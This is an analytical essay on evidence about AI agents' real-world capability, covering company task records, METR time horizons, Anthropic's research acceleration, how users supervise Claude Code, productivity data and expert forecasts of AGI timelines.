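OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Such changes can greatly raise or lower the overall completion rate. For example, if an agent completes 60% of routine tasks and 10% of novel ones, and researchers go from delegating 80% novel tasks to 80% routine ones, the overall rate rises from 20% to 50% although the agent hasn't improved. If the agent then improves to 80% on routine tasks and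 30% on novel ones, and researchers respond by returning to 80% novel tasks, the overall rate falls to 40%. OpenAI could separate the effect of better agents from that of changes in delegation by running its October agents on a sample of the tasks from March.

Researchers use the agents a great deal. In October the median researcher used $2,400 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users used at least $23,000. Infobae reports that agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May. In a survey, researchers said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the agents for three months or, in answer to a separate question, 30% of their computing. These answers are hypothetical, and researchers don't pay for their own computing, so the figures are better evidence of enthusiasm than of value.

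Most of the ideas still came from people. Researchers in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, and one said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. Some complained that agents lacked "research taste" and produced "AI slop" that needed close review. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

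This division of labour resembles the results of METR's and Epoch AI's tests, in which agents were better at carrying out research than at choosing or judging it. OpenAI's September data supports the same reading, because high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text agents produced.

### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

The writer Ramez Naam thinks records like these should replace METR's chart as a guide to what agents can do. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published similar data when it launched Gemini 4 Argon. METR's 80% horizons are measured in hours. The OpenAI figure would be lower if Naam had not adjusted it to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

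Naam puts the gap at 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Those ratios imply horizons of about 8.8 and 6.2 hours, which are extrapolations from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), not direct measurements by METR. The index combines many test scores into one number, and among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five points. If Naam had used METR's own estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, 3 hours 6 minutes, the gaps would have been about 12 and 21 times. That comparison probably understates the gaps, since OpenAI's researchers had newer models by October.

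He also argues that agents are improving much more slowly in real work than METR's trend predicts, at least at 80% success. OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. The last two rows below come from fitting the kind of curve METR uses to each month's two success rates, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
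| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 80% horizon is close to Naam's figure and hardly grew in seven months, which supports his argument. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6 times, doubling about every five months, slightly slower than the recent estimates of about four months for METR's tests. Both horizons are rough estimates, especially the 80% horizon, which lies far outside the range of the two groups of tasks. Still, they suggest that agents improved quickly on long tasks while continuing to fail many short ones.

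Failures unrelated to task length could produce this pattern. An agent with a constant hazard and a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of about 2 hours 35 minutes. If 15% of its tasks also failed whatever their length, perhaps because the request was unclear or the agent lacked access to a file, its 50% horizon would fall by about a quarter, to 6 hours 7 minutes, but its 80% horizon would fall to 42 minutes. If 20% of tasks failed for such reasons, the agent would have no 80% horizon, however capable it was. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove some of these failures, but it can't remove those that neither he nor OpenAI can identify. He says that his conclusions don't depend much on the size of the adjustment.

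Selection may also lower the success rate on short tasks. Researchers will often do a ten-minute fix themselves, because explaining it to an agent and checking the result would take nearly as long. The ten-minute tasks they do delegate may therefore include a high proportion of awkward ones. A chart of delegated tasks can't show how agents would have done on the tasks researchers did themselves.

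The two sources may also measure human time differently. METR's times are for skilled newcomers to the code, who took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers in the 2025 comparison. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own staff, 16 minutes would be between 1 hour 20 minutes and 4 hours 48 minutes on METR's scale, a range that includes Mythos Preview's horizon. On the same assumption, Google's nine minutes would be between 45 minutes and 2 hours 42 minutes. Naam accepts that this difference could explain a tenfold gap but points out that his gaps are larger. Settling the matter would require knowing what kind of person the OpenAI and Google estimates assume.

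Even a large gap between the two measures would matter less if both grew at the same rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* argued in 2025 that, even if its measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would lead in under a decade to agents that do a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. Naam's claim about slow growth is therefore the more important one, and the evidence for it depends on the success rate he chose.

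That choice is reasonable for work without supervision. An employer who can't check each result needs at least 80% reliability and usually far more, and judging by OpenAI's records, agents seem to reach that only on short tasks. The 50% horizon is more relevant for a researcher who checks everything, since a failed attempt uses only some computing and a few minutes of reading. A direct test would be to time a staff member and an outsider on each task in a random sample of OpenAI's real tasks, with the original wording and files.

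### Claude in Anthropic's own research

Anthropic publishes less detail about success rates, but it has an index of the share of its research and development that Claude "leads". Claude leads a task when it can complete most of the work from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, according to Infobae. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. None of the measured tasks ran entirely without people.

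An index with a threshold can rise quickly after a modest improvement. Suppose "most" means more than half, and Claude could do 45% of each of a hundred similar tasks in February and 55% in August. The share of tasks it led would jump from zero to 100%. A large improvement that stays entirely below or above the threshold would leave the index unchanged. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so an outside check would be useful.

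METR carried out a broader check between 12 August and 29 October. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing and staff, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. In a report published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

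The more precise estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. thezvi notes that someone looking only at the public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate.

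METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If Anthropic's rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been about 1.2, so AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.6. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

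Most of the help came from agents assisting researchers, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. The result is therefore better evidence that agents are valuable when they work with people than that they can work alone.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls, where users of the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR regarded this as very weak evidence. Earlier in the year, in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had objected to the sample size, wording and framing of a staff survey and cited its own research on how poorly people answer such questions. In METR's first trial with open-source developers, participants believed that AI had made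 them about 20% faster when it had made them slower.

The two figures do not necessarily conflict, because speeding up one person's work is different from speeding up a company. If work that took 52% of the time between an idea and a better model is done 12 times faster, the bottleneck formula gives an overall speedup of only 1.9 times.

Another possible explanation is faster growth in spending and other inputs. Naam reports that, in an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, this growth appears to account for much of the acceleration, though the analysis does not establish how much came from AI. This can be compatible with METR's finding about training compute, since a company can also hire more researchers, buy more data or run more experiments. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with its competitors. A company that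 is behind can improve faster by adopting methods that others have already shown to work.

Progress at OpenAI gives some support to these alternatives. iXBT reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch index. Epoch AI estimates that the whole frontier has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only about 17% higher, although its researchers also use agents heavily. The comparison is rough because the periods overlap, OpenAI paused some training during the summer, and its researchers' use of agents grew most in the last few months. If AI is the main cause at Anthropic, OpenAI's rate should rise noticeably over the next year.

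METR also gives reasons its estimate could be wrong. The index measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other abilities. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look fast. On the other hand, Anthropic could speed up further as it automates more of its research. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

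Readers can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing what drives the speedup would help other developers go faster and so increase the risks that concern METR. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and wants AI companies to compete on openness.

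METR's judgement is more credible than a company's own claim because METR is independent. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. METR also concluded that Anthropic, its host, had understated the acceleration in its public risk report in August. But the public can't see the evidence and has to trust METR's reading of it, which METR itself considers less than ideal.

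### How users supervise agents

Staff at AI companies are unusual users because they have unlimited access to the newest models and expert knowledge of how those models fail. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, describes a much wider group, including Claude Code users.

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median is about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. These figures measure the agent's own working time, so they can't be compared directly with METR's horizons.

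Claude Code users approve individual actions less often as they gain experience. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

These changes make sense together. A new user who approves every command has little need to interrupt, because refusing permission has the same effect. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when it goes wrong. In Feng and his coauthors' terms, such users move from approver towards observer, but they still correct the work, which a pure observer could not do. Claude Code also stops itself, and on complex tasks it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it.

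Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's employees intervened in an agent session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while success on their hardest tasks doubled. The employees may have learned to write better instructions, and Anthropic can't separate that effect from better models using these records.

The study suggests that people give agents less autonomy than the models could handle. This is plausible for a programmer who watches the agent out of habit. But stopping an agent early can also be sensible, even when it could have continued, because a check after one minute can catch a misunderstanding that would waste the next hour. The data is also nearly a year old and comes mostly from programming, where people can read what the agent has done and undo it. It can't show how much freedom a bank would give an agent that handles payments.

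### From activity to output

Hanania writes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who consider AI a normal technology prefer market indicators to charts of capability. So far, those indicators show a large increase in AI use and a smaller increase in what firms produce.

Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise correspondingly. At the 180% figure, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8/1.3 = 2.15).

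One reason is that coding is only part of making software. Someone also has to decide what to build, review the code, test it with users and prepare the release. If coding became 2.8 times faster and nothing else sped up, the bottleneck formula would give 30% more output when coding made up about 36% of the work. That share seems reasonable, but the calculation assumes that all the extra activity is useful.

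Review alone can also limit output. Suppose a team writes 10 changes a week and its reviewers have time to check 13. With agents, the team writes 28 but can properly review only 13, so activity rises 180% while output rises 30%. The other 15 wait or go out without proper review. Buying more agents would only lengthen the queue. At Socket, human reviewers kept up with the agents, but probably by reading less carefully.

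OpenAI expects something similar in research. As agents take over more tasks, it expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and limit progress. A shortage of computing power may limit progress too. Agents can also remove some bottlenecks. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had failed, but attendance fell so far in 2026 that one team stopped holding them.

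Some of the additional activity is also less valuable than the work people did before. When code takes less effort to write, programmers write things they would have skipped before, such as a small tool for a single analysis or a third version of a page. These additions can be useful, but on average they matter less than the tasks people were already willing to spend days on.

Demand is also a limit, because users have only so much time to try new programs. If every developer releases 30% more, the average program may get fewer downloads. But counts of releases and downloads miss other benefits, such as programs that a firm writes for its own use. A developer might also use the time saved to fix bugs or go home earlier. The results are good evidence that coding activity greatly overstates the gain in output, but they don't show that the real benefit is only 30%.

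Surveys of whole firms show a similar gap between use and results. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Only 37% of respondents reported any effect of AI on operating profit, about the same as the year before.

An agent can be useful without noticeably changing a large company's profit. Suppose a firm with $100 million in operating profit employs 200 clerks at $60,000 each, and agents save 5% of their time. The saving is worth $600,000, or 0.6% of profit, before the cost of the agents. The firm gains this only if it employs fewer clerks or finds other valuable work for them. If the clerks just have less work to do, the agents have helped them without raising profit. And if competitors adopt the same agents, customers may get most of the benefit through lower prices.

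The McKinsey figures also rely on managers' accounts of their own companies. "Scaling" may mean that one department has gone beyond a trial, and few managers can tell how profitable the firm would have been without AI. Many of the agents were also new, so a firm that began using them in the spring would have had little time to reorganise its work before the survey. If results stayed flat for several more years, it would be harder to attribute them to this delay.

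Adoption across the whole economy is lower and rising more slowly. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau surveys that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. The survey question covers any kind of AI, so a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements counts as much as a company that runs thousands of agents. Most American firms are also small, so the share of firms using AI is a poor measure of the share of workers or output affected.

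Slow adoption fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that firms will take much longer to reorganise than developers take to improve their models. It is weaker evidence about what agents can do, because a firm may hold back over privacy, liability or the cost of connecting old software. Firms that have bought agents and still get little from them provide better evidence, particularly if they can say whether the agents failed at the work or people were slow to use the finished work.

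## Forecasts and expert surveys

Forecasters have two main ways of estimating when agents will be able to do most computer work. They extend a measured trend to a level they associate with that ability, or they ask people for dates and probabilities. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews the forecasts of five groups of experts. Every group had shortened its estimates in recent years, and none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable.

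### How the method and the wording change the answer

*AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a very simple extrapolation from the revenue of frontier AI companies, which it puts at about $20 billion a year and growing by a factor of 4.1 each year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the output of the world economy, after ln(5,000)/ln(4.1) = 6 years, at the end of 2031. The group gives this extrapolation some weight but notes that revenue trends change all the time and that nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to AGI.

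Time horizons also lack a clear threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the concept may stop being meaningful for tasks of several weeks, because people can divide a month-long software project into parts in a way they can't divide an hour of debugging. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and other agents could divide up the work, together they might be able to complete a project of almost any size. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

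Survey respondents choose their own trend and threshold, but their answers depend heavily on the question. In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Korzekwa and colleagues report that respondents gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, and a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every occupation. The 69-year gap therefore probably arises because respondents think of different things when they answer the two questions.

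Forecasts of "human-level AI" may describe different events. The AI Futures Project often forecasts the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. An agent could reach that level and still be unable to run a café. Automating all remote work would also require judgement and coordination, and automating every occupation would require physical work as well.

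### AI 2027 and its grades

The AI Futures Project's best-known forecast is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's founder, considered 2027 the most likely year, but his median was 2028. Other contributors expected slower progress, and the post suggests reading the scenario as about the 80th percentile for speed.

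*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. Averaged over categories, measured progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. The scenario places its 2027 events about 21 to 33 months after its publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, they would fall about 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029.

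The average combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. AI also sped up AI research less than predicted, and the rest of the scenario depends more on this speed-up than on revenue.

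Many of AI 2027's qualitative predictions were accurate. It predicted that in 2025 computer-using assistants would "struggle to get widespread usage" while specialised coding agents began to change programming, and the group behind it judged that both had happened.

By August 2026 the group put the pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead also explain their preferred way of dating the Automated Coder. It uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. If uplift is now u, the Automated Coder requires U, and the excess over 1 doubles every d months, the wait is

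d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median guesses were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 months, which give 21 months, or May 2028. The result depends strongly on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. With the 4x uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in April, the date would be September 2027. With 1.04x, the lower estimate from METR's second trial with developers, it would be spring 2030.

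Kokotajlo was struck that his extrapolations from uplift, revenue and time horizons gave nearly the same date. But he chose the uncertain parameters for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. The group acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, though it tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters.

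### The revision of November 2026

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast dates much earlier because of METR's report on Anthropic. They now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. A company with such a system would do better relying on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

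In early 2026 Lifland's median for full coding automation, a less demanding milestone, was in the early 2030s. In August Halstead gave the Automated Coder only a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. These revisions show that the group responds to evidence, but also that one report can move its dates by years.

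Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's estimates that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. At the low end of METR's range, however, AI would account for 80% of a 30% increase, a speed-up of only 1.24 times. That is within the 1.15–1.3 range that Ryan Greenblatt expected for this year, according to thezvi, and would justify a much smaller revision.

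Lifland and colleagues get similar dates from several methods. They get late 2027 by extending the trend in Anthropic's automation of its own tasks, and mid-2028 by extending its staff's self-reported uplift. Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027. These methods rely heavily on one company's data, so an error in it could affect several of them.

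The full model also assumes that AI develops good "research taste", or skill at choosing which experiments to run, early on. In its median matching run, AI already matched the median human researcher on this skill in September 2026. Preliminary results by P-Zero Research partly support the assumption, since they put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts, but only on tasks whose answers can be verified. METR's experience with designing evaluations calls the assumption into question, because its staff found none of the AI designs useful. If AI's research taste doesn't carry over to work of this kind, the model's dates are too early.

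In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Barring a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Panels and prediction websites

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gives much later dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the panel's April and May 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction). Under the survey's demanding definition of AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent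 human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The often-quoted date of 2050 therefore assumes that the panelists will agree before 2100. Without that assumption, multiplying the two medians gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

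The question is also about what panelists will agree on, which isn't quite the same as what will exist. In an earlier wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each of several scenarios had come true, and it first reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* showed why this was wrong. For example, someone who gives rapid progress a 30% chance may expect almost all panelists to recognise it if it comes and almost none to claim it otherwise. The most likely share is then close to zero. The institute has since corrected the wording in *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question asks for a probability, but an expert who expects colleagues to dispute a real AGI would still give a lower number.

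On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, the median forecasts in late July 2026 were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". About 1,800 people had contributed to the first forecast and about 1,900 to the second. Neither question requires the AI to do paid work. The second also requires robotic skill, so its later date may partly reflect expectations about robots.

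| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
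| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a Turing test, a language-reasoning test and a school mathematics exam, and masters a video game | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a long Turing test and tests of knowledge and coding, and assembles a model car | Median October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, within the cost limit | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
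| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | Unaided machines outperform people at every possible task | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | Every occupation is fully automatable | 50% by 2116 |

The forecasts are about different events, but that can explain only part of the spread. Automating all white-collar work is close to the panel's definition of AGI. Lifland and colleagues give it about even odds before 2028, while the panel's experts give AGI about a 20% chance by 2039. The panel answered before METR's report on Anthropic, but its members tend to change their views slowly. Over the nine months to spring 2026, 74% of participants moved by no more than one point on a ten-level scale of AI's expected impact by 2040.

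### Forecasts that have come due

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. She started from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she went higher in case the faster recent trend was real. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once each, and Cotra had raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours.

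METR's November update put the time horizon of models including GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Forty hours is at the top of Cotra's January range but less than half her March guess. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would reach only about 52 hours by the end of December. Her January forecast was too low and her March correction was probably too high, though the comparison is imprecise because the update used new tasks.

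The panel's forecasts were also too low. The median expert predicted that the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours, while the median superforecaster predicted 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. If the working week is a 50% horizon, METR's past ratios between the two horizons imply an 80% horizon of roughly 4 to 10 hours now. The median expert didn't expect an 80% horizon of eight hours until 2030.

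That estimate also counts against AI 2027, whose central trajectory put the 80% coding horizon at about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026. Ten hours is three to four doublings short, or more than a year at the current rate. Yet Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's acceleration of research is five months ahead of the scenario. Either agents speed up research more than their time horizons suggest, or one of the two estimates is wrong.

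Older forecasts of test results were sometimes much too low. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025, and domain experts gave it an 8.6% chance (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

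But not every group underestimated benchmark scores. In the AI Futures Project's survey of forecasts for 2025, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the best model reached 81%. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The respondents' median forecast for when AI would be better than people at every cognitive task was 2030, so they expected much faster progress than the panel's experts do.

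Company predictions for agents have mostly been too optimistic. In January 2025, Sam Altman suggested that agents might join the workforce that year. This was reasonable for programming, where Claude Code was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year by September. He also expected agents to make a material difference to companies' output, but even in 2026 most firms in McKinsey's survey reported no effect on profit. Mustafa Suleyman expected that by 2025 an agent would be able to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Luna, an agent that runs a shop, started with $100,000 in 2026 and had about $61,000 left after five months. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in July 2026 that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. His remark is somewhat more credible because Meta sells AI and would benefit if people thought progress was faster.

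### Why tests and workplaces surprised people differently

Forecasters who extend a long-run trend will underestimate progress when growth speeds up. Cotra allowed for this, but at first added only a few hours to the forecast. Developers also train models on the kinds of work that tests measure. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an important range of task lengths in METR's earlier suite held only 14 tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering. OpenAI had explicitly trained its Codex models for these skills, so their scores could rise without a similar gain in other work.

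Work that passes an automated test may still be unacceptable to a colleague. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Firms also have to find suitable tasks, check the output and reorganise around it. A forecaster who assumes that workplace use will follow test scores can therefore overestimate the effect on companies, even while underestimating the scores.

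Revenue is an exception, because forecasters underestimated it. Customers may be paying for agents that help with part of a job, or for trials that haven't yet affected profits. Spending on AI is therefore a poor measure of how much work agents complete.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* says that accurate benchmark forecasts don't settle the argument over dates, because two people can expect the same scores and still disagree by decades if one of them considers benchmarks a poor guide to human-level ability. Epoch AI sees this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize.

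### What would change each side's mind

The AI Futures Project has said it will track company revenue, coding time horizons, harder benchmarks and how much AI speeds up research. Early in 2026 it warned that these measurements would probably not show with high confidence by the end of the year whether a takeoff would begin in 2027. METR's report was the largest influence on the project's November forecast, so if a repeat of that investigation produced a lower estimate, the project's dates should move later.

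Naam, who prefers company records to benchmarks, should expect faster automation if the 80% horizons at OpenAI and Google start doubling every four months. He also wants Anthropic, the company with the largest reported acceleration, to publish comparable data. That would show whether Anthropic has the same gap between tests and daily work.

Evidence on whether progress on verifiable tasks carries over to other work could inform both sides. MIT Technology Review considered this question central to METR's update, according to Newsroom America. The AI Futures Project's assumption about research taste will become more plausible if METR's staff begin to use evaluations that agents design. If horizons on software tasks reach several months while people still have to choose the experiments, Naam's doubts will look better founded.
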